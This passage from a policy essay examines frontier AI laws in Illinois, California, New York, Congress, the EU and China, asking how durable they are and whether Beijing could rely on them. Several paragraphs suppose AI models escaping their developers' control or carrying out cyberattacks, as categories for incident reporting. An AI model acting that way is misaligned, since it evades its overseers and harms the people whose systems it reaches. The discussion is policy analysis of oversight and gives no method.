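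From January 2029, the second law requires anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with state law to register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law's rules on independence. Auditors may not assess their own work, and individuals may not audit a matter for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months, or look for a job there during the audit. The legislature dropped a proposed one-year ban on joining the company after the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and start work there a month later. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules. The audit report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

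California will have qualified auditors, but for now frontier developers won't have to use them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. If the legislature later added an Illinois-style audit requirement to SB 53, there would already be people qualified to carry out the audits.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would assign two checks to different outsiders. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that one outsider would check whether a developer had followed its framework, and another, a licensed verification organisation, would judge whether the framework was adequate. Illinois lacks the second check. A licensed assessor could object to the phrase "a period we consider appropriate"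 even if the company had never broken that promise.

According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, large developers would have an annual audit, and very large ones would also have ongoing assessments by a licensed organisation. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, puts the threshold for very large developers at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A new Under Secretary would license and oversee the verification organisations, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

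| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, every year, with ongoing assessment of the very largest |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody in advance | The state, by registration or designation | The Commerce Department licenses those who judge adequacy |
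| What does the auditor judge? | Whether the developer complied | Controls needed to comply with state law, or a model's risks | Compliance and, for the very largest, whether the framework is adequate |

A congressional discussion draft from June 2026 would have gone further in one respect, by having licensed auditors check companies every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Illinois law gives auditors access only to "materials", which may or may not include questioning engineers or testing the model. In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill would also displace state frontier laws, so Congress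 could replace the Illinois audit before anyone carries one out.

Licensing could leave too few independent auditors, because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them and many of those work for the developers. If Commerce licensed only three organisations, each would depend heavily on a handful of clients, and a developer unhappy with one could threaten to move to another. According to the newsletter, the bill would require Congress's audit office to examine the market's capacity and independence every year. The newsletter also reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, because he does not think third-party audits are enough.

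### Would a rival state believe the auditor?

Officials in Beijing would have reason to doubt both an auditor the company chose, which may want to keep the client, and one the US Commerce Department licensed, which may want to keep its licence. The Commerce Department also administers American export controls on advanced chips to China. Officials in Washington would have similar reason to doubt any evaluator that answered to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

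How much the government's involvement adds to an auditor's credibility depends on the risk. American officials have strong reason to want an honest report on whether a model might escape its developer's control, since Americans would be among the first victims. A government licence should therefore make the auditor more believable on that subject, both at home and abroad. But the American government might be glad for a domestic company to have a model that could break into Chinese networks, and Beijing would expect a licensed auditor to know that.

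A biased report is still useful, because bias affects the credibility of good news much more than bad. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 70% chance that an American company kept to its framework last year. A strict auditor gives a clean report to 95% of companies that kept to their frameworks and 20% of those that did not. A friendly auditor gives one to 99% and 80%. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule implies that a clean report should raise the officials' estimate to 92% if the auditor is strict, but only to 74% if the auditor is friendly. A report that is not clean should lower it to 13% if the auditor is strict and 10% if the auditor is friendly.

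| | After a clean report | After a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| Strict auditor | 92% | 13% |
| Friendly auditor | 74% | 10% |

A clean report from the friendly auditor hardly changes the officials' minds, but a critical one is as damning as a critical report from the strict auditor. An audit law like Illinois's could therefore be quite useful to a rival state for catching breaches, even if the rival regards every American auditor as soft. It is much less useful for reassurance, which the officials need before they ask their own developers to hold back. This assumes that companies don't redact the criticism. If the officials suspect that companies black out the worst findings, they should trust clean-looking reports even less.

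Other states may also not know whether an auditor is strict or lenient. The Illinois reports will help a little, because each must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. After several years, foreign analysts could see which auditors had ever criticised a client and give more weight to those auditors' clean reports. They would learn very little from an auditor that had never found a material deviation at any developer.

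Other states would have more reason to trust an auditor whom neither the company nor its government had picked, such as the outside experts the European Commission can appoint. Beijing might not consider Europeans neutral between China and the United States, but they have less to gain than a licensed American auditor from overlooking a Californian company's breach. Their findings would help Chinese officials only if the Commission published or shared them. Even a trusted report would describe the company's conduct under last year's framework, which the company may since have rewritten.

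## How easily the laws can be overridden or changed

An audit can show only that a company followed its framework while a law required it to. California's legislature can repeal SB 53, and Congress can override it without California's consent. In the earlier example of the officials in Beijing, the 80% chance that the law would survive the period in question was invented. A realistic figure depends on who can weaken the law, how many others would have to agree, and how much warning foreigners would get.

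### The Senate vote and the executive order

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace a state's AI rules by passing a statute, which is called preemption. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

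The lopsided vote against the moratorium protects SB 53 less than it might seem to. The vote came three months before California enacted the law, and the moratorium offered no federal safety rules in place of state ones. A senator who voted against it might still support replacing SB 53 with similar federal rules.

President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

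An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The president can use one to have them sue California, but the order does not change what SB 53 requires of a company. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and an order can displace state law only if it draws on one of these. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

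The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's briefing, describes two arguments the task force could use against New York. One is that requiring disclosures violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. The other is that New York's rules burden trade between states because they in effect control how a developer manages its model everywhere. Both arguments could also apply to SB 53, and a company could raise them itself if California sued it.

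In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", which the order could not do. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their rules on their own use of AI. The framework has no legal force, and "undue burdens" is too vague to show whether SB 53 would count as one.

So far the administration's political pressure may have done more than its legal arguments. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill much like SB 53. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its own AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group,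 said the new version dropped many important testing requirements. Foreign officials who watch only the courts could miss the risk that a legislature drops or weakens a law under political pressure.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have put forward two versions of a federal law, and Trahan has since outlined a third on her own. Their joint discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The displacement would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the draft would federalise the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena. OpenAI has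 proposed a similar exchange, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause before they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The June draft would also have overridden a California law on publishing summaries of training data, which the July bill would probably leave in place. The change did little to protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they deal with exactly the subjects the clause still covers.

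Under section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The section has no expiry date.

The word "new" is open to dispute. If it means obligations that a state creates after Congress passes the bill, SB 53 would survive because it took effect in January 2026. If it means obligations beyond those in other law, SB 53 is at risk of being overridden. The word "enforce" suggests that the sponsors wanted to cover existing laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of laws the clause targets. A judge may still give the bill's wording more weight than a sponsor's summary.

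On the sponsors' reading, the bill would affect the main parts of the state laws as follows.

| Part of the state laws | Likely effect of section 9(b) | Federal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework and release reports | Displaced | Similar duties, with minimum requirements for frameworks that the Commerce Department would set |
| Following the published framework | Unclear, because the three areas concern disclosure, audits and reporting | The same duty |
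| Reporting incidents to the state | Displaced | Reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, with copies for state attorneys general who ask for them |
| New York's register of large developers | Probably displaced | A federal register |
| California's whistleblower protections | Probably survive | None in the sponsors' July summary |
| General laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | Survive | Not needed |

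The last row would protect the lawsuit that California's Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November, because neither of the laws he used targets AI developers.

Preemption would not necessarily leave the public worse off. The federal bill would count theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a death or an injury. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

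The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued. In the earlier example, a company expected to gain $167 million from an early release and had a 50% chance of being punished. If a court treated the breach as continuing, the expected fine would match that gain after 334 days. That is still a weak deterrent, but under SB 53 a prosecutor would have to find more than 300 separate violations to reach the same expected fine.

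The July bill would give large developers a year from enactment to publish a federal framework, but section 9 has no delayed start. If that section applies to existing laws, California could lose the power to enforce its framework duty up to a year before the federal one began. The bill would also let the Under Secretary, an appointed official, release companies from the law without a vote in Congress by raising the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which companies it covers. The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, and would have to match them to the risk and publish any increase at least 180 days before it took effect.

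### What a three-year expiry would mean

The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He meant that a three-year freeze would stop states from responding to new risks. Keith's report places the freeze in the FRONTIER Act, but the July text has no such limit. The idea comes from the June draft and could return in a later compromise.

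A foreign planner would need to know which provisions expired. If only the preemption clause lapsed, the planner would lose little, because the federal duties would continue and California could normally enforce SB 53 again, unless its legislature had since repealed it.

An expiry date on the federal duties themselves would do far more harm, because it reverses the default. A permanent federal law stays in force unless the House, the Senate and the president agree to change it (or Congress overrides a veto), whereas an expiring one lapses unless they agree to renew it. Suppose each of the three is 80% likely to support the law, independently of the others. They would renew an expiring law only 51% of the time, but all three would oppose a permanent law, and so repeal it, less than 1% of the time. In practice their views are not independent, so the gap would be smaller, but still large.

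The expiry date also limits how far ahead a foreign government can rely on the law. If the law took effect in January 2027 and expired in January 2030, Chinese officials could not use it to support an understanding about models trained in 2030 and 2031. They might also expect American companies to delay a risky release in late 2029 by a few weeks, until the law expired.

### From a ceiling to a floor

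On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act with a different preemption clause. It would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones (floor preemption), whereas the July version set something closer to a ceiling. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

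Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer may depend on how they compare them. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, but two of its four kinds of incident must involve a death or injury, which the July bill would not require. If the federal deadline were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York's law would require faster reports but cover fewer incidents. A court that compared the laws provision by provision could keep the 72-hour deadline and apply it to New York's narrower list of incidents. If it compared them as a whole, it might keep or discard all of New York's reporting rules.

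A floor would still make the American commitment somewhat firmer, because California could no longer release companies from their duties by repealing SB 53. Congress still could, by later turning the floor into a ceiling. If the 80% chance that the law survives reflects a risk of about 10% that California repeals it and another 10% that Congress overrides it, a floor would raise the chance of survival to 90%. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the company will hold back would rise only from 0.64 to 0.68, because the company could still rewrite its framework.

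### The incoming Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. A ceiling without strong federal duties is therefore unlikely to pass after January. Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, would reject one and is drafting a bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

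Passing a floor would be harder, because Trump will still be president and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

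Congress is probably less likely to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the next two years than it was in 2026. Foreign governments planning further ahead have to allow for another election, which could change those odds.

The technology industry wants a single national standard, and Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at the same panel that differing state rules burden small companies most. A foreign government might also prefer federal law, because the federal government can make promises to other countries and California mostly cannot.

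### Quebec's bet on a Californian law

Article I of the Constitution forbids U.S. states to make treaties, or to enter into any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power without the consent of Congress. SB 53 breaks neither rule, because it is a domestic law that creates no obligations to anyone abroad. China would therefore have no legal complaint if California repealed it, and California's governor could not change that by signing a binding agreement with Beijing to keep the law.

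Courts have nevertheless left states some room. California caps greenhouse gas emissions and makes large polluters hold a tradable allowance for each tonne they emit. In 2014 it linked its market with a similar one in the Canadian province of Quebec, so a factory in Quebec can meet its obligations with allowances that California issued. In 2019 the Trump administration sued, claiming that the linking agreement was an unlawful treaty or compact and interfered with federal foreign policy.

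In *United States v. California* (2020), federal district judge William Shubb rejected these claims in two decisions. He found that the agreement was not a treaty, and that it did not need Congress's consent, partly because it left each side free to change its own programme or withdraw. He also found that the federal government had not shown a clear conflict with its foreign policy. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2021 after Joe Biden became president. A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, so another judge could still strike down a similar agreement on AI.

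Quebec has relied on a Californian statute for more than a decade. The freedom to leave helped make the link lawful, but it also makes the link a weak commitment. Quebec manages this risk by being able to respond when a partner leaves. Ontario joined the market in January 2018, and its new government withdrew about six months later. California and Quebec blocked transfers with Ontario's accounts and continued without it.

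An arrangement on AI would be harder to protect in this way. California and Quebec track emissions allowances in a shared registry, so each can see what the other's companies hold. California keeps its AI incident reports, however, confidential. If an American company published the weights of a dangerous model, Chinese officials could let their own developers do the same, but they could not undo the first release.

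The president's foreign policy can also override a state disclosure law, which is an exception to the limits on executive orders. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court held, five to four, that the law interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. If a president reached an agreement with China on frontier AI and SB 53 interfered with it, a court might set SB 53 aside without any new federal statute.

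### The White House Accord

The federal government has not used its power over foreign affairs to give company promises legal force. Its own agreement with AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

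A foreign government may learn something from the president's signature, especially about what he would like companies to do, but less about what will happen when a company finds the Accord inconvenient. Any signatory can leave the Accord, and the next president can ignore it. The Accord does not displace SB 53, so a company that leaves it must still follow its published framework under California law.

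### How the European Union changed the AI Act

The European Union has already loosened its AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The National Law Review reported that the package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin.

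The Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

There is some reason for optimism in that European lawmakers left the frontier duties alone when they amended the Act under pressure to cut regulation. A likely reason is that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, while companies with general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice to follow. That is less reassuring than a firm political decision to protect the frontier rules would have been. The Omnibus also shows that the EU can postpone a binding duty days before it takes effect, though anyone following the process had about eight months' warning.

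The Commission has a quicker way to narrow the Act. Companies must normally treat a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can raise that figure itself. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. The Commission could still classify a model below the new figure as a systemic risk, but only case by case.

### Who can change a Chinese standard

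Under China's Standardization Law, the national standards authority issues recommended standards such as GB/T 45654-2025, and committees such as TC260 do the technical work. The authority has to review each standard, generally at least every five years, and revise or withdraw it if it is out of date. It doesn't need approval from the legislature or a court to do so. It normally publishes a draft revision for at least 60 days of comment, and it consults the public before withdrawing a standard, normally for at least a month.

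A mandatory standard involves more of the government. The responsible ministry organises the drafting, the standards authority manages the process, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves the standard or authorises another body to do so. China also notifies the World Trade Organization of draft mandatory standards that may affect trade, so foreign governments can comment.

Companies usually get time to adapt when the text of a standard changes. The authorities published the standard GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025, and it took effect that November. But officials can change how strictly they apply a standard when they register a service without giving notice. The Cyberspace Administration of China could tell its officials to accept a chatbot with 85% acceptable answers instead of 90%. It would not have to publish the instruction, so a foreign government reading the standard would see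 no change.

The registration rules rest on the Interim Measures of 2023, which seven government bodies issued together. The April 2023 draft was considerably stricter than the version they adopted three months later, which exempted, for example, services that companies do not offer to the public in China. Chinese regulators can therefore loosen planned rules about as quickly as they can tighten them.

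### How many bodies must agree

State legislatures can move quickly too. New York amended the RAISE Act to cut its maximum fines by 90 percent about three months after Governor Hochul signed the original bill, although she had made the amendments a condition of signing.

The table ranks the instruments from the easiest to weaken to the hardest, by the number of bodies that must agree to a formal change. The count is a rough guide, because three approvals are sometimes little harder to get than one, such as when one party controls a state's whole government or when Chinese ministries answer to the same leadership. The AI Act is ranked hardest to weaken because approval in the Council normally takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are ranked as easier to weaken because either the state or Congress can do it.

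| Instrument | Bodies that must agree | Number | Usual public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company | 1 | None before the change; SB 53 requires publication within 30 days after it |
| White House Accord | Any signatory, for its own promises | 1 | None |
| Recommended Chinese standard (GB/T) | The standards authority | 1 | Normally at least 60 days for a revision; none if officials merely apply it less strictly |
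| EU Code of Practice | The Commission and the AI Board | 2 | No fixed period |
| Mandatory Chinese standard (GB) | The responsible ministry, the standards authority, and the State Council or a body it authorises | 2 or 3 | Normally at least 60 days |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Both houses of the state legislature and the governor, or both houses of Congress and the president | 3, by either route | The public passage of a bill, usually months |
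| EU AI Act | The Commission, which must propose the change, the Parliament and the Council | 3 | The public passage of a law, about eight months for the Omnibus |

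## Whether foreign governments rely on these laws

A foreign government would usually have months of warning before a bill weakening SB 53 passed. That warning is useful only to a government that relies on the law, and there is no direct evidence that any does. Accounts of the 2026 talks between the United States and China describe no policy that either government changed because the other country had written companies' safety promises into law. The closest available study, whose authors mostly work at Chinese universities, describes none either.

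This doesn't prove that nobody relies on the laws. SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by the end of November 2026, and governments rarely publish the reasoning behind their security decisions. But the talks were an obvious occasion for one side to cite its laws as assurance or for the other to ask about them.

### Noticing, copying and relying on a law

A government relies on a foreign law when, because of that law, it takes a risk it would otherwise avoid. Reading the law or passing a similar one is not reliance. One test is whether the government would have to reconsider its own policy if the foreign law were repealed. New York copied most of California's SB 53 in its RAISE Act, but the RAISE Act would work just as well if California repealed SB 53.

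The European Union's privacy rules are an example of relying on another country's laws. Companies may freely send Europeans' personal data to a country if the European Commission has formally found that the country protects it adequately. The Commission studies the foreign law and how officials enforce it, publishes its reasons, and reviews the finding at least every four years. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the finding for the United States, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Thousands of companies then had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

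No government appears to have made a comparable finding about SB 53, the RAISE Act or China's standards. The EU wrote its own binding law for frontier developers, so it doesn't need to trust California's. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the absence of global AI rules an enormous risk, according to the Slovak news agency report *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (SITA, 2026). He was talking about international rules, not judging SB 53, but he would have had less reason to worry if he had thought American law already protected Canadians.

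Some reliance would be hard to detect. A ministry might drop a plan to test American models because California already requires developers to assess them, and never announce that it had done so.

### What researchers at Chinese universities took from the American laws

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) examines both American statutes closely. It recommends that China require frontier developers to keep safety frameworks, which it calls frontier safety policies.

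Their reason is domestic. A national emergency plan published in February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that a safety framework would help with the first two. For prevention, a developer would decide in advance what safeguards a dangerous capability requires, and for monitoring, it would test for that capability at set intervals.

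They would build this into the existing registration of AI services. Before launching a chatbot, a developer would have to show officials a framework that names several capability thresholds above the model's current level, with the safeguards each would trigger. The model would also have to undergo tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps those the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. The state could prescribe the safeguards, or developers could choose their own thresholds "in the spirit of SB53".

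Such a system could be stricter than SB 53 even if developers chose the thresholds, because officials could refuse to register a service until they were satisfied. The idea also has a precedent in China. Zhang and colleagues point out that the February 2024 document behind GB/T 45654-2025 told developers to watch for models that could replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard's list of risks omits these risks.

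The study therefore shows that the laws have been noticed and proposes copying them, but it gives no evidence that anyone relies on them. It comes closest to the question of reliance when it observes that American state laws generally cannot be preempted without an act of Congress, despite President Trump's executive order of December 2025. A Chinese planner would need to judge how durable the laws are, but Zhang and colleagues don't go on to ask what risks China could take based on that judgement. When they discuss Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, they conclude that China should put such requirements into its own binding rules.

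The study's six authors are scholars, who don't speak for regulators either. Four work at Chinese universities and the other two at Williams College and Oxford. Two of the six had funding from British AI safety programmes. The study reports no official Chinese assessment of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI repeatedly during the year. The Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI.

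| Date in 2026 | What officials said or agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on AI safety | What the protocol would contain |
| 20 September, New York | The two delegations discussed AI during trade talks | Nearly everything, in China's published account |
| 25 September, Washington | The White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
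| 10 November, New York | Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release | Whether any developer would have to use them |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | The exact wording, and how the understanding would work |

No account of these contacts reports that either side offered its domestic law as assurance. In May, Bessent said the two countries could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), China's account of the September talks in New York, covers AI in one sentence.

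Expectations for the Washington summit were low. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026). The summit nevertheless produced the dialogue and the incident channel, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes it as unclear how serious an incident would have to be before anyone used the channel. The United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

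Bessent's November speech came closest to the subject of company safety frameworks, because a framework depends on tests before release. He also wanted the two countries to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", but added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, mentions no law that would require a developer in either country to adopt what the officials learned.

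American officials would have trouble presenting SB 53 as a guarantee. The administration has been trying to get rid of state AI laws it considers burdensome, so a Chinese negotiator could reply that SB 53 might not last. Chinese officials would have trouble presenting GB/T 45654-2025 as a guarantee because it requires no test of whether a model can hack. These problems may explain why neither side seems to have raised its laws, though the full discussions remain private.

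Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, a way of managing Chinese AI that requires no trust in Chinese regulators. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would need an American licence to supply such chips to customers. The United States has commercial and military reasons for these controls, and would probably want them even if it thought Chinese safety rules were excellent.

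### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military AI. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, but its scope is unclear from his words, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

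These could be very different rules. Suppose a commander orders a swarm of drones into battle and the drones then choose their own targets. The operation satisfies the narrower rule because a human launched it, but it breaks the broader one if choosing a target is a military decision. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave another version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That version doesn't mention military operations. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

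Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. A statute could define those decisions. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American military. Congress has passed neither. SB 53 can't define which military decisions must stay with people, because it regulates companies, not the armed forces. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans a new command for autonomous warfare.

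Even a short written text would help, because officials in both countries could ask whether a particular weapon complied with it. They can't usefully do that while the only record is one minister's paraphrase.

### Trump's claim that China has no guardrails

In an interview broadcast by CBS on 8 November, Trump was asked whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, then added, "And China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

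This is wrong as a description of Chinese regulation in general, because China registers public chatbots and has a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. Regulators can also act quickly on a specific product. Zhang and colleagues recount that when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the authorities moved to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

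The claim is closer to the truth if "guardrails" means binding rules against releasing a model with catastrophic capabilities. Zhang and colleagues write that China's measures mainly address content and ordinary security harms. Voluntary safety practice is also limited. They report that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework it promised, and they cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. But the US federal government has no guardrails in this narrower sense either, since the binding American rules on frontier risk come from the states.

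The remark is also some evidence that China's laws do not reassure the United States. China has a much stronger system of prior approval for AI services than America does, but the American president gave it no credit in public. He may have known about the rules and left them out to make a political point. His officials expressed distrust in more detail. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese developers copy American models, which he called stealing, and that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In November he said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, a goal that would be less urgent for a government that relied on Chinese regulation.

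### The case that legal force helps

A statute gives other governments a fixed public text. Chinese lawyers can read SB 53 without asking OpenAI or the White House what it means, and can quote it if a company later behaves differently. Such a text can also make comparison easier, as the study by Zhang and colleagues shows. They found that the dangers listed in SB 53 closely match those in TC260's governance framework. Their own definition of an AI catastrophe fits both the Californian definition of catastrophic risk and the most severe tier in China's natural disaster plan. Negotiators have less to settle when they already agree on which disasters to prevent.

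But the text reveals only a company's obligations, and a rival government mainly wants to know how the company behaves. SB 53 permits redactions and confidential reports, which leave that behavior largely hidden.

Legal force also means that developers can be penalized for breaches. The fines in California and New York are too small to matter to a leading developer, so a foreign government should give them little weight. It can give more weight to an American prosecutor's lawsuit against OpenAI after a visible accident, even though he sued under older laws. The European Union adds a larger fine and an enforcer outside the United States.

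The most promising argument is that a later agreement could build on domestic laws. The new incident channel needs a source of information, and several laws already require developers to report incidents. Suppose an American developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that its model has carried out a cyberattack serious enough to be reportable under every law. The developer would have to report it to New York by 4 March, the European AI Office by 6 March and California by 16 March. The White House could then warn Beijing, if state officials or the company had told it about the attack.

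The weak point is that no law requires anyone along this chain to inform a foreign government. The state definitions also exclude many accidents that another country would want to hear about, probably including the attack on Hugging Face.

The two governments could agree on a lower threshold for the channel, such as any escape in which a model reaches computers outside its developer's control. Each would then have to change its domestic rules so that companies reported such escapes in time. China's guidelines for AI service emergencies might help, since they already sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, though companies don't have to follow them. Existing laws would make this agreement easier to write but would not replace it.

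### The case that each state can waive its own rules

A state can stop enforcing its own law, and foreign governments can't appeal. It is most tempted to do so when a rival is catching up and a dangerous model looks valuable.

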